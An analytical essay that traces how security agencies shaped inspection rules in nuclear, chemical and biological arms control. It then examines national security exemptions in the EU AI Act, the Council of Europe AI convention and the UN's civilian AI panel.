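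Inspectors would probably have had to board warships or get very close to their launchers to verify a limit. The US Navy would not accept this, because its long-standing policy was to refuse to confirm or deny that any particular ship carried nuclear weapons. The policy made it harder for an enemy to tell which ships mattered most, and spared allied governments an awkward question when American ships came into port. New Zealand had turned away an American destroyer in 1985 because the Navy would not say whether the ship carried nuclear weapons.

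In July 1989 two non-governmental teams tested ways to detect a nuclear warhead on a ship in the Black Sea. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, had arranged the experiment with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. The Soviet navy let American scientists put a radiation detector on a launch tube of the cruiser *Slava*, where it picked up gamma rays from the warhead inside. Soviet scientists detected neutrons from the warhead with equipment in a helicopter tens of metres away.

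The experiment showed that an instrument could find a warhead without anyone opening the missile. But shielding could defeat a distant detector, a navy could keep extra missiles ashore, and a detailed reading of the radiation might reveal something about the warhead's design. Inspectors would still have needed to get near the ships, which was the Navy's main objection.

The two governments settled for declaring each year how many long-range nuclear cruise missiles they planned to deploy at sea, with a maximum of 880 each. These promises were outside the treaty, and neither side could send inspectors to check them.

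The Navy's position under the same treaty helps show how much of this was about security. The Navy accepted inspectors at its ballistic-missile submarine bases, where they could count the warheads on a missile they had chosen. Those submarines existed to carry nuclear weapons, so a visit revealed little that the other side did not already know. Searching an attack submarine or destroyer would have exposed much more, including its sensors and conventional weapons. The Navy therefore had a real secret to protect, but it is less clear that this required a complete exclusion, since inspectors might have checked missiles at factories or as crews loaded them in port.

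In 1988 Paul Nitze, a senior arms control adviser to Reagan, suggested banning nuclear cruise missiles at sea, which would have reduced the threat to American coasts and ships. The Navy opposed him. In September 1991, two months after START was signed, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw its nuclear cruise missiles from ships and attack submarines, without asking for inspections. A failed coup in Moscow had changed the strategic situation in the meantime, so the Navy's earlier objections may have been sincere. Still, the missiles proved easier to give up than control over who came aboard, as Halperin's account of what agencies value would predict.

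### When the agencies want inspectors

The information that inspectors bring home can lead a security agency to support inspections. As early as 1951, the CIA assessed which superpower would learn more from mutual inspection. Its analysts thought the Soviet Union would "gain heavily" in atomic research, but they expected the United States to learn more about general matters, such as economic conditions and the quality of weapons, because Soviet society was so closed. Eisenhower valued a test ban partly as a way to get "qualified observers" into the Soviet Union.

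The best example of military and intelligence leaders supporting a treaty with inspections is New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010 to limit long-range nuclear weapons. It allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year and required regular exchanges of data. Admiral Mike Mullen, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and General Kevin Chilton, who commanded American nuclear forces, both supported it. Chilton argued that without a treaty Russia would be free of limits and the United States would know less about what Russia was doing. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, said that from an intelligence point of view the country was better off with the treaty. The Senate approved it by 71 to 26.

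To win votes for the treaty, President Obama promised to spend about 85 billion dollars over ten years on the nuclear weapons complex, a side payment much like Kennedy's. But the payment does not fully explain Chilton's argument, because his command also gained from the inspections themselves. A commander who cannot see the other side's forces has to plan for the worst, and satellites cannot count the warheads inside a missile.

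Where inspectors could go largely explains the contrast with the CIA's reported position in 1987. The earlier American demand might have brought Soviet inspectors into plants unrelated to the banned missiles. New START confined inspectors to declared sites for strategic weapons, where staff had experience of Russian visits under the earlier treaty. These inspections gave American agencies a regular view of Russian forces and exposed little that the agencies were not prepared to show. The agencies lost that view in 2023, when Russia suspended its part in the treaty's transparency arrangements.

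## Inspections for chemical and biological weapons

A pesticide factory uses some of the same chemistry as a nerve agent factory, and a vaccine plant has much of the equipment needed to grow anthrax. Treaties against chemical and biological weapons therefore have to cover thousands of civilian sites as well as military ones. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the weapons but has no inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 created an inspectorate, and any member can ask it to inspect almost any site in another member's territory. Governments spent years trying to add inspections to the biological treaty, until the United States rejected the draft protocol in July 2001.

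### The American retreat on chemical inspections

A challenge inspection is one that a state demands because it suspects another state of a violation. In a position paper from the 1970s, the US Department of Defense called mandatory challenge inspections essential to any chemical weapons agreement. Vice-President George Bush proposed them in a draft treaty that he took to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva in April 1984. Under the draft, a state could not refuse a short-notice inspection of any place its government controlled. Because the Soviet state owned nearly all Soviet industry, this wording would have exposed far more of the Soviet economy than of the American one.

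Soviet negotiators at first refused mandatory challenge inspections. In 1986 Douglas Feith, a Pentagon official who followed the talks, saw "not much prospect for progress", the Los Angeles Times reported in *Soviets Stall on Chemical Arms, U.S. Aides Say*. Other governments were also less keen on these inspections than Washington was, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *International Chemical-Arms Ban Draws Closer*. In August 1987 Eduard Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister, accepted mandatory challenge inspections.

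American officials now had to decide what they would allow at home, and they took almost four years. In May 1991, after the Gulf War, President Bush issued a *Statement on Chemical Weapons* (1991), held by the George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, in which he promised to speed up the talks. He gave up the right to retaliate with chemical weapons once a treaty was in force. He also dropped a plan to keep 2 per cent of the American stockpile until every state with chemical weapons had joined. Challenge inspection remained the main dispute.

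In July the United States, with Australia, Britain and Japan, proposed a much weaker system. Covington (1991), a colonel who ran the chemical weapons negotiations branch of the Joint Chiefs' staff, explained it to army officers in *Chem Inspection*. Inspectors and the host would negotiate for up to six and a half days over the boundary of the site and what inspectors could do inside it. The host would have the final say on what inspectors saw, though it would have to offer other evidence if it closed a building to them. Covington acknowledged that this preserved "some right of refusal".

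France and Germany were the loudest critics in Geneva, while China and the non-aligned states gave the plan unexpected support. CBW Events' *July 2021 selections* (2021) records that Martin Lancaster, a congressman who observed the talks, thought the plan would make the treaty "no better than 10 or 15 percent" verifiable, though it is unclear what this figure measures. The British government had been arguing for more thorough inspections than the plan proposed. According to Hansard (1991), its minister Douglas Hogg told Parliament that intrusive challenge inspections were still essential, but he also described the plan as American proposals that Britain had co-sponsored.

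Soviet commentators dismissed the 1984 draft as a ploy. Covington argued instead that "anywhere, any time, with no right of refusal" went well beyond what the United States had meant. But by Covington's own account the draft referred to unimpeded access to any government location, which is hard to reconcile with that view. Most likely, the United States made the demand before studying what it would mean at home, as it had with intermediate-range missiles. Commentators noted in 1991 that it had yet to rehearse a challenge inspection with controlled access at any of its most secret sites. The offer of a narrower version is evidence against the Soviet view, since officials who only wanted to kill the treaty would not have needed to make it.

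### Who feared what

Unnamed Pentagon sources told reporters they were worried about stealth aircraft, because an inspector who sampled the vapour near a plant might identify the special chemicals that makers used to harden the aircraft's fabric. The Pentagon had evidence for this kind of risk. *U.S. Capability to Monitor Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1994), a report by the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, described mock inspections that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory had studied. At a rocket propellant plant, the team took samples only from outside the building, but laboratory analysis still revealed classified ingredients.

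The intelligence agencies were more concerned that other countries would cheat. They had little confidence that they could detect banned activity, especially on a small scale. A stockpile of 100 tons or less might be enough for a war between neighbours, whereas the Soviet Union had declared about 40,000 tons. The agencies also warned that a country could cheat by exploiting the treaty's delays and access limits, which American negotiators had sought in order to protect American secrets. They nevertheless supported the treaty. The CIA director's arms control staff called it a "net plus", because years of declarations and inspection data would help the agencies track foreign programmes.

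Chemical companies feared that inspections would expose their trade secrets. In September 1990 the government staged a trial inspection at a Monsanto herbicide plant in Luling, Louisiana, and asked a Monsanto engineer who did not know the plant to join the inspection team and act as a spy. The engineer worked out some confidential details of the production process by looking at the equipment and auditing records. Officials replied that the test was unrealistic, because the engineer had two and a half days to spy, had no inspection work to do and was less closely supervised than the rest of the team. The industry's main trade association then helped write the treaty's confidentiality rules and supported the result.

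The Pentagon had a real secret to protect, but it did not justify closing whole sites. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker 2002) reports that British officials ran their own trial inspections at government facilities and concluded that they could give some form of access to every building, however sensitive. American officials told the Senate committee that access to parts of certain facilities would be unacceptable. The two countries' secrets are not identical, but Britain also had nuclear weapons and advanced military aircraft to protect.

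The Pentagon did not get everything it wanted. France proposed amendments to strengthen the July plan, reportedly with support from other Western states and the Soviet Union. The final treaty sets shorter deadlines.

### How managed access works

The treaty's rules for managed access, which let a host shield unrelated secrets, are in *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site.

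The procedure begins with a request to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which employs the inspectors. The accusing state names the country and the site, cites the rule it thinks the country has broken, and supplies the information behind its suspicion. The OPCW's executive council can then stop the inspection within 12 hours if three quarters of its 41 members vote to do so. The United States had not wanted the council to have this power, because it did not want other countries to block its requests. The host country learns the location at least 12 hours before the inspectors land.

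The accusing state also draws a perimeter around the site, at least ten metres outside any buildings or security fences. The host can propose a different perimeter, but it has to contain the whole of the requested area. If the two sides still disagree 72 hours after the inspectors reach the site, the host's version stands. At a site the host has never declared to the OPCW, these are the latest times allowed:

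| Hours after landing | Stage |
|---|---|
| 12 | The host starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
| 24 | The host accepts the perimeter or proposes another |
| 36 | Inspectors reach the perimeter, where they can watch the exits and sample air and soil |
| 108 | Inspectors go inside |

A host that uses all the time allowed therefore has about five days between learning the location and letting inspectors in. According to Tucker, the inspection itself can last at most 84 hours, unless the host agrees to more.

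Inspectors and the host negotiate what happens inside. The host can

- remove sensitive papers and cover equipment or displays;
- log off computers and switch off instruments that show data;
- limit chemical analysis to whether listed chemicals, or the substances they break down into, are present;
- let inspectors choose only a certain number or percentage of the buildings;
- in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to some areas.

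The limit on analysis solves much of the stealth problem, because a test that reports only whether a nerve agent is present reveals nothing about a fabric or a fuel. The limit on buildings hinders inspectors more. If one building out of 20 contains banned work and they choose five at random, they have a 25% chance of picking it, though a good tip would improve the odds.

In return, the host has to make every reasonable effort to show that anything it hides is unrelated to the accusation. It might lift part of a cover, or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. It is not allowed to use national security to conceal a violation. Inspectors cannot always tell when a host is doing this, but they can report how much it cooperated. A host that covers everything will look suspicious.

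The rules also give local commanders a good deal of influence. Covington expected them to help negotiate the perimeter and recommend what to hide, and told them to "hold the line" against revealing too much. By 1994 the Pentagon's inspection agency had prepared for the chemical treaty with at least 118 exercises and mock inspections, and it kept a database of more than 11,000 contractors so that it could warn them quickly. As Allison's organisational model would predict, the armed forces found inspectors easier to accept once they had a routine for handling them. The Senate committee reported that no earlier arms control inspection appeared to have seriously compromised classified information.

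### What managed access left unsolved

Managed access let governments give inspectors partial access to a secret site, which made the treaty acceptable to the American military. General John Shalikashvili, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, testified that the treaty was "clearly in the national interest" (Vogel, 1997, *The Chemical Weapons Convention*). The armed forces gave up little by supporting it, because Congress had already ordered the destruction of the American stockpile. The Senate approved the treaty in April 1997 by 74 votes to 26.

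Samples from outside the perimeter remained a problem because inspectors have an explicit right to take them and the limit on analysis covers only work inside the site. The Senate committee thought such sampling would probably lead to some loss of classified or commercial information. In 1998 Congress barred inspectors from sending samples taken in the United States to foreign laboratories. It also let the president refuse any inspection that might threaten national security. The treaty contains no such right of refusal, so domestic law now gave American security agencies much of what the United States had failed to get in Geneva.

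Civilian firms received less help than the military. The Pentagon's inspection agency could escort inspectors at defence sites but had no authority to do so at ordinary chemical plants, and the committee asked Congress to change this. Officials expected American industry to receive 53 routine inspections a year at first.

Managed access also cannot guarantee that inspectors will catch a cheat, because five days may be long enough to move or disguise the evidence. Karen Jansen, an American army officer who had led inspections in Iraq after the Gulf War, argued that trained inspectors could still tell when a site was "not quite right", even if the host had had months to clean up. American intelligence analysts drew the opposite lesson from Iraq, because they did not expect a full account of its weapons even though inspectors there had far stronger powers than the chemical treaty would give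 them.

No member had requested a challenge inspection by August 2002, although the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violations and Cuba had accused the United States over its base at Guantánamo Bay. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) still described such a request as "uncharted territory", even after a 2018 gas attack killed about 43 people in the Syrian town of Douma.

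Tucker suggested several reasons for this reluctance, including fear that the accused state would retaliate with its own request and the need to protect intelligence sources. The need to protect sources gives intelligence services an informal veto over accusations as well as access, because a government has to supply the information behind its suspicion and may not be able to if the service that collected it objects.

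### The biological weapons protocol

The Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after joining the Biological Weapons Convention, and the treaty had no means of detecting it. In 1995 members began negotiating a protocol to strengthen the treaty. Tibor Tóth, the Hungarian diplomat who chaired the talks, circulated a compromise text of about 210 pages in the spring of 2001.

States would have had to declare their main biodefence work (research on protection against biological attack), their highest-security laboratories, many vaccine plants and some work with dangerous organisms. A new organisation would have made short visits to randomly chosen declared sites, where the host would have controlled access. It could also have investigated suspicious outbreaks and facilities, subject to votes in an executive council.

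The Harvard Sussex Program's *The CBW Conventions Bulletin* (2001) carried a warning in June that the United States would receive most of the blame if it rejected the protocol. On 25 July the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that his government could not support the text, even with changes. He argued that the protocol would not help catch cheats, would put national security and business secrets at risk, and could weaken export controls.

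Inspections can be both too weak and too intrusive. An inspector at a drug company might learn about a valuable strain of bacteria and still miss a vial of anthrax in a freezer. But the inspections were weak partly because American negotiators under President Clinton had already resisted routine visits.

**Business secrets.** Commercial secrecy helps to explain why the United States wanted weak visits, but not why it rejected even weak ones. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) attributes the American refusal to concerns about proprietary information. American drug companies did lobby against routine visits, and a stolen microbe can be more damaging than a glimpse of a chemical reactor, because a competitor can grow more of it. But the chemical industry had similar fears and helped to design rules it could accept, and European governments with large drug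 industries were ready to work from Tóth's text.

**Secret biodefence projects.** In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet. A Pentagon agency had assembled a small germ factory in Nevada from equipment sold on the open market, and another planned to make a strain of anthrax that might resist vaccines. Officials said the work was defensive, but other governments could easily have suspected otherwise. The Harvard Sussex Program argued that month that routine declarations of the location and general nature of such work would have reassured other states, whereas leaks alarmed them. The agencies clearly had secret work to protect. But the bomblet and factory projects began under Clinton, whose government stayed in the talks, so these projects alone cannot explain the decision to leave.

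**Export controls.** Members of the Australia Group, an informal club of mainly Western governments, restrict sales of materials that could help a weapons programme. Iran and several other countries wanted the protocol to loosen these restrictions, and the United States refused. The chemical treaty had raised the same issue, and Vogel found that Senate staff worried that many of its signatories expected easier trade in chemicals. The dispute made the protocol harder to accept, but the United States could have kept bargaining over it.

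George W. Bush took office in January 2001, and his government was sceptical of several arms control treaties. A review by several agencies that spring advised against the biological protocol. In December John Bolton, the administration's senior arms control official, tried to end the mandate of the group negotiating it. But the administration did not reject every kind of inspection. In January 2002 Bolton called challenge inspections under the chemical treaty "a flexible and indispensable tool".

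The case for a Pentagon veto in 2001 is therefore circumstantial. The armed forces and the CIA had reasons to oppose declarations and visits, and their departments took part in the review. But if the White House already opposed the protocol, the Pentagon's opposition added no constraint in Tsebelis's sense. Papers from the spring review might show whether the agencies changed anyone's mind or only supplied the arguments.

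### Was biology simply too hard to verify?

Biological weapons are harder to police than chemical weapons. A chemical arsenal useful in war takes many tons of agent, but a few grams of bacteria can grow into a dangerous stock within days. The same fermenters can make vaccines and weapons, and a government that cheats can sterilise them before inspectors arrive. According to Jansen, inspectors in Iraq could photograph, sample and read documents without restriction, but they never found the filled biological weapons that many had expected. In July 1996 their biological team, the 36th to visit, left after two days because Iraqi officials insisted on choosing whom it could interview.

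The American intelligence agencies supported a chemical treaty that they doubted they could verify, because they expected to learn more with it than without it. The same argument could have been made for the biological protocol. Random visits would probably not have exposed a hidden programme, but declarations would have given analysts something to compare with other intelligence, and investigators could have visited the site of a suspicious outbreak.

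Biology therefore explains why any protocol would have been weak, and it gave everyone in Washington who objected a stronger case. But the United States' European allies faced the same biological difficulties and were prepared to accept the text. The United States refused it because it had more secret biodefence work than they did and its new leaders expected less from a weak agreement. In the chemical weapons talks, a president who wanted a treaty had set a deadline, so his agencies had to find inspections they could accept. No one put the same pressure on the agencies in 2001. The group negotiating the biological protocol has not met since that summer, and Wasil and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the Biological Weapons Convention still had no formal process for inspections.

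## National security exemptions in European and UN rules on AI

Drafters left military work out of the first international rules on AI from the start, and European governments then extended the exclusion to national security as a whole. Defence and intelligence agencies never had to explain in public which sites or secrets they wanted to protect. This makes their influence harder to trace than in the nuclear and chemical talks, where agencies argued over inspection clauses that diplomats had already proposed.

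The European Union's AI Act bans a few uses of AI, including most live face recognition by police in public places. It requires testing, record-keeping and registration for uses it classes as high-risk, and regulators can ask to see the records. The Act requires disclosure but does not provide for foreign inspections of military sites. Article 2(3) determines who is exempt.

### How the exemption grew

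The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, published its proposal for the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal excluded AI systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes" and did not mention national security. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where the member states' governments meet, then had to agree on a text.

Slovenia, which chaired the Council in the second half of 2021, circulated a draft of the AI Act that added national security to the exemptions. *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)*, a paper by ECNL, a legal campaign group in The Hague, compares this draft with the earlier one and gives Slovenia's reasons. Slovenia argued that public international law, which already applied to armies, was a better framework for lethal force, and that the EU's founding treaty left national security to the member states.

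Ambassadors settled the Council's position on 18 November 2022. It exempted AI for military, defence and national security purposes because a number of member states wanted this, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations*. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Council's general approach on the AI Act provides for wide-ranging exemptions* pointed out that this would have let governments escape even the ban on live face recognition by citing national security. Parliament's position of June 2023 kept the Commission's narrower exemption. In November 2023 governments were still asking for broad derogations, according to ANSA's *Uphill road in negotiations on European AI rules* (2023).

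| Draft | What falls outside the Act |
|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | Systems developed or used exclusively for military purposes |
| Slovenian presidency, late 2021 | The same, plus systems exclusively for national security |
| Council, November 2022 | Military, defence and national security purposes |
| Parliament, June 2023 | Systems exclusively for military purposes |
| Council's offer, December 2023 | Systems exclusively for military or defence purposes; a separate sentence protects the member states' powers over national security |
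| Final Act, 2024 | Systems exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever carries out the work; the separate sentence also remains |

The Council's offer of December 2023 comes from a negotiating text that Henning published in full in *The Member States' Wish List*. In that draft, "exclusively" applied only to military and defence systems. The final Act also exempts systems used exclusively for national security, so the governments ended up with wider wording than they had proposed during the last round of talks. Henning noted that officials still had to settle some points in technical drafting after the politicians had announced a deal. The national security wording may have returned then, or in the last hours of the talks.

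### Why Parliament gave way

Negotiators from the Council, the Parliament and the Commission began their final meeting on 6 December 2023. Spain, which chaired the Council, wanted a deal before the European elections and before Hungary's turn to chair it. One official recalled that the group turned to the list of banned uses at six in the morning, after a night of bargaining on other subjects.

Negotiators had not settled the national security question when the talks resumed on 8 December. IAPP's *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations* reported that countries led by France were asking for a broad exemption. Parliament was divided, according to Henning. Of its two lead negotiators, Brando Benifei opposed the Council's security demands and Dragoș Tudorache supported them for at least part of the talks. The leader of the Socialist group, whose party governed Spain,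 also supported them. Agence Europe called the outcome a victory for the Council on security issues.

A person who took part in the talks for Parliament said of national security, "This battle was one of the toughest and we lost it." In return, Parliament got safeguards on police use of the riskiest systems. Police need permission from a court or another independent authority to use these systems, and have to register them and assess their effect on people's rights.

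Tsebelis's theory helps to explain Parliament's defeat. If the talks had failed, there would have been no AI Act to cover intelligence services. The governments would still have got what they wanted on this point, while Parliament would have lost everything else in the law.

The Council's voting rule strengthened the governments that cared most about national security. A law of this kind needs the votes of at least 15 of the 27 states, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. France has about 15 per cent and could not have blocked the Act alone, but eight other states, including Italy and Romania, backed its position on national security. Together the nine have about 43 per cent, enough to block the Act. Agreeing with France in a meeting does not prove that all eight would have voted against the whole Act, but a country chairing the Council had good reason to avoid that risk.

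### What France wanted, and for whom

*France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025) is an investigation for Investigate Europe, a journalists' cooperative. It draws on more than 100 documents from closed meetings of the member states' ambassadors and on interviews with people who were present. On 18 November 2022 the French representative told the other ambassadors that "the exclusion of security and defence" had to be maintained "at all costs". The investigation names Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Bulgaria as supporting France at a later meeting.

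Slovenia had added a national security exemption to the Council's draft a year earlier, so France was defending an existing exemption. The minutes show how strongly France supported it, but not that France thought of it first.

The French government did not answer the journalists' questions, but foreign minister Jean-Noël Barrot confirmed their main point in parliament a few days after they published. In *Directive européenne sur l’intelligence artificielle*, a question to the government in January 2025, Ugo Bernalicis accused ministers of secretly opening the way to live face recognition. Barrot replied that France had asked for derogations, as it always did when the Commission strayed into national security. He also gave an industrial reason, saying that parts of the Act would have left Europe dependent on American and Chinese tools.

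There is good evidence that the French government pressed for the exemption, but much weaker evidence that a particular ministry or service was behind it. An ambassador speaks for the whole government, and the minutes do not record who had briefed the French ambassador. The most detailed French document, a letter of 24 November 2023, came from the secretariat-general for European affairs, an office under the prime minister that reconciles the ministries' views before France states a position in Brussels. Any pressure from the interior ministry, the defence ministry or an intelligence service would therefore not be identifiable in the letter.

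The demands mainly reflect the concerns of police forces and the interior ministries that run them. The letter called it "very important" to be able to search for people by signs of their religious or political beliefs, such as a badge, if they were involved in violent extremism or posed a terrorist risk. Bernalicis quoted the passage without this condition, which made it sound broader. France and six other states wanted police to be able to use live face recognition for more crimes. Greece wanted to exempt prisons and border zones, and Spain defended software that predicts crime.

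The pressure most likely came from interior ministries, perhaps together with domestic intelligence services, though this is an inference from what governments asked for. Defence ministries had less reason to press for changes, because every draft had exempted the military. The French interior ministry is also responsible for the domestic intelligence service, so it had an interest in both policing and intelligence.

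### The treaty and the court

The governments' best argument is that the EU can act only where its members have given it the power, and they had not done so for national security. Under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". On this view, an exemption leaves each country's parliament and courts to supervise the intelligence services, and does not give those services special treatment. Anton Ekker, a Dutch lawyer who is very critical of governments' use of algorithms, told the journalists that national constitutions would still prevent many abuses.

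The governments fought for a clause in the Act because the EU's Court of Justice reads the treaty more narrowly than they do. In 2020 it ruled on a case brought by La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group, against rules that made telephone and internet companies keep data about their customers. The Court held that a government cannot escape EU law merely by acting to protect national security. EU law applies when the state places duties on private companies in a field that EU law covers, though not to security measures the state carries out entirely by itself.

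Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), by the legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, traces how governments responded to the Court. In 2021 they tried to add a wider exemption, covering companies as well as public bodies, to a planned law on electronic privacy. That law stalled, and almost the same words went into the AI Act, which applies the exemption "regardless of the type of entity" doing the work. France led this campaign and had a motive largely unrelated to AI, since it had been on the losing side in Court.

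Vogiatzoglou argues that the clause contradicts the Court's case law, which outranks ordinary EU legislation. The conflict may be narrower, because the Court decided whether governments could escape existing EU rules, and legislators are usually free to leave a product out of a new law. The ruling still limits the exemption's effect. If an intelligence service's AI system uses personal data that a private company collected, EU data protection law can apply even though the AI Act does not.

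Article 4(2) concerns who may regulate intelligence services. It does not show that regulation would expose anything dangerous. For comparison, the governments accepted in their own December 2023 draft of the Act that police using live face recognition should obtain a judge's permission and notify a regulator. The notice would leave out "sensitive operational data". As with managed access in the chemical weapons treaty, an outsider can check that the police followed the rules without learning the details of an investigation.

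The governments proposed nothing similar for the intelligence services. Secrecy could justify treating them differently, since the existence of an intelligence system may itself be secret, while police use of cameras is public knowledge. But ECNL argued that the Act's requirements are very basic and mostly ensure that a system is accurate, secure and works as specified. An intelligence service would presumably want that too. Secrecy therefore justifies a narrower exemption than the one the governments obtained, and their wish to keep the EU out of national security better explains the rest of the exemption.

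### What "exclusively" leaves in

Many dual-use systems stay within the Act because of the word "exclusively". The explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act spell out the rules.

| Invented example | Does the Act apply? |
|---|---|
| A company builds targeting software and sells it only to armies | No |
| A company sells a face-recognition system only to an intelligence service | No, although the seller is private |
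| The company sells the same system to police as well | Yes, to the company and the police; the intelligence service's own use stays exempt |
| An army lends a military surveillance system to border police | Yes, once the police use it |
| A defence ministry buys a chatbot that anyone can buy | Yes, to the maker; the ministry's military use stays exempt |

The exemption is of limited use to companies. Vogiatzoglou expects suppliers that sell to both intelligence services and other customers to need two versions of a product, one that complies with the AI Act and one that need not. A supplier could instead sell the compliant version to everyone, and she doubts that a separate product for intelligence services would always be profitable. The exemption applies most fully to systems that an agency builds for itself.

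But the clause assumes that someone can tell the purposes apart, which Vaynman and Volpe found difficult with AI. ECNL called it practically and legally impossible to decide in advance that a technology is only for national security. Its example was Pegasus, spyware nominally meant for national security that police forces allegedly used too. A company that writes software to search through messages has no reason to distinguish between a bomb threat and a drug case. Military purposes are not always obvious either. ECNL asked whether soldiers on a peacekeeping or humanitarian mission would be using face recognition for a military purpose. Adding "defence" to the final text broadened the exemption without answering that question.

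The line between national security and public security is also unclear. According to the Court, a threat to national security is serious and either present or foreseeable, whereas public security concerns the general and permanent risk of crime and disorder. A company cannot apply this test when it puts a product on the market, because it does not know what threats its customers will face.

Maggiore and colleagues warned that police could freely use AI to watch climate protests by citing national security. Such surveillance would be hard to justify under the Court's definition, which requires a threat capable of seriously destabilising the country. But the government invoking the exemption is the first to judge whether it applies, and a challenge may come years later. Rosamunde van Brakel, who teaches the legal and ethical issues of AI in Brussels, told the journalists that oversight mostly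 begins after a violation and that the people affected may lack the means to complain.

### The Council of Europe's convention

While the EU was negotiating its law, the Council of Europe was drafting the first binding international treaty on AI. The Council is a separate organisation that works mainly to protect human rights, and its 46 members include all the EU states. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, requires governments to assess the risks AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, offer remedies to people harmed by AI, and set up independent oversight.

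The convention treats national security and national defence separately. *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (Rotenberg, 2025) reprints the text with the official explanatory report. Under Article 3(2), a state need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security, "with the understanding that" those activities respect international law and democratic institutions. Article 3(4) excludes national defence without any such understanding. Its wording comes from the Council of Europe's 1949 founding statute, which excludes defence from all of the organisation's work.

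According to the explanatory report, a dual-use system remains covered when it serves purposes other than national security, and ordinary police work remains covered unless national security is at stake. The report also notes that international law still applies to military AI.

The national security clause in the Council of Europe's AI convention came mainly from the EU's side. According to *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), which draws on interviews with people involved in the negotiations, the European Commission negotiated for the EU and slowed the talks until the member states gave it instructions in November 2022. The instructions, given in the same month that the member states' ambassadors settled their position on the AI Act, did not allow the Commission to accept rules on national security. Babická and Giacomin, two lawyers at the International Commission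 of Jurists, go further in their commentary *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI*, writing that the Commission lobbied to exclude security and defence. The two accounts are consistent, because negotiators who may not accept a rule have to argue against it.

The United States wanted the convention to cover national security. American officials reasoned that any government could apply to join, and that a country such as China would find it harder to do so if the rules applied to its security services. They also thought states that respected human rights should not exempt themselves on security grounds. The Americans gave in when the Europeans refused to agree.

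This is surprising given the size of the US intelligence services. The services may have seen little to fear in general principles that largely repeated existing commitments, especially since defence was excluded anyway. American negotiators may also have found it easy to support a rule that they expected others to refuse, as they had with inspections in the early 1980s. Hoxtell's interviews do not settle why the US took this position, but they show that not every government with secrets to protect demanded the exemption.

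Campaigners objected before the EU's AI Act or the Council of Europe's AI convention was final. EDRi's *Potential loopholes in the AI Act could allow use of intrusive tech* (2023) warned that both bodies were about to leave a large gap in their rules. The European Convention on Human Rights already allows governments to restrict certain rights for national security if the restriction is permitted by law, necessary and proportionate. *Limitations Related To National Security In CoE Framework Convention on AI*, a position paper from CINGO, the Council of Europe's own conference of non-governmental organisations, proposed that the AI convention either use the same test or leave out national security, so that courts could weigh security against rights.

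The drafters reply that this human rights law still applies. That answer is reasonable for the Council of Europe's members, because people can take them to the European Court of Human Rights. It is weaker for the United States, Japan and Canada, which are parties to the UN's main treaty on civil and political rights but not to the European human rights convention. CINGO had raised this point during the talks.

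The reply also omits what the AI convention would have added. A human rights court usually hears a case after someone has been harmed and has found out about it. Risk assessments and independent oversight could reveal a problem earlier, but security work is exempt from those duties. *The Council of Europe's draft AI Treaty* (Lamont, 2024) quotes an open letter in which civil society groups predicted "little meaningful protection" if the convention exempted both national security and private companies. The final text lets each state choose whether to apply the convention's detailed duties to companies or deal with the risks in some other way.

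The convention is not yet in force. By late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan, but only one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. The European Parliament had approved it by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The treaty needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe members. The EU is not a member, so at least three of the remaining four must come from member states.

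Ratifying the convention changes little for European security agencies. In its *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), the European Commission wrote that the EU planned to implement the convention entirely through the AI Act, and noted that the two have matching exclusions for national security and military work. Lamont doubted that the US Senate would ratify any new human rights treaty. If Lamont is right, the Europeans' exemption did not keep the United States out.

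### The UN's civilian panel and dialogue

In September 2024, UN members adopted a declaration called the Global Digital Compact, in which they agreed to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular global dialogue about governing it. The General Assembly set up both in August 2025, and both deal only with the non-military domain. The panel's 40 experts summarise existing research in a yearly report, and governments, companies and campaigners discuss AI policy at the dialogue.

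The General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote, so no tally shows who insisted on the limit. The United States had led the Assembly's first general resolution on AI, in March 2024, which also covered only non-military systems, so it at least accepted the limit and probably wanted it. It is not known whether the Pentagon asked for it. A simpler explanation is that the UN leaves weapons to disarmament diplomats, who have their own resolutions on military AI.

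The limit keeps the panel from assessing autonomous weapons or software that helps commanders choose targets. It is narrower than the European exemptions in one respect, because much intelligence and surveillance work is not military. The panel could study how governments monitor their citizens and argue that this falls within its mandate. It is harder to tell how the limit applies to general-purpose models. The panel can presumably report that a commercial model is good at finding flaws in software, but describing how an army uses the same model would exceed its mandate.

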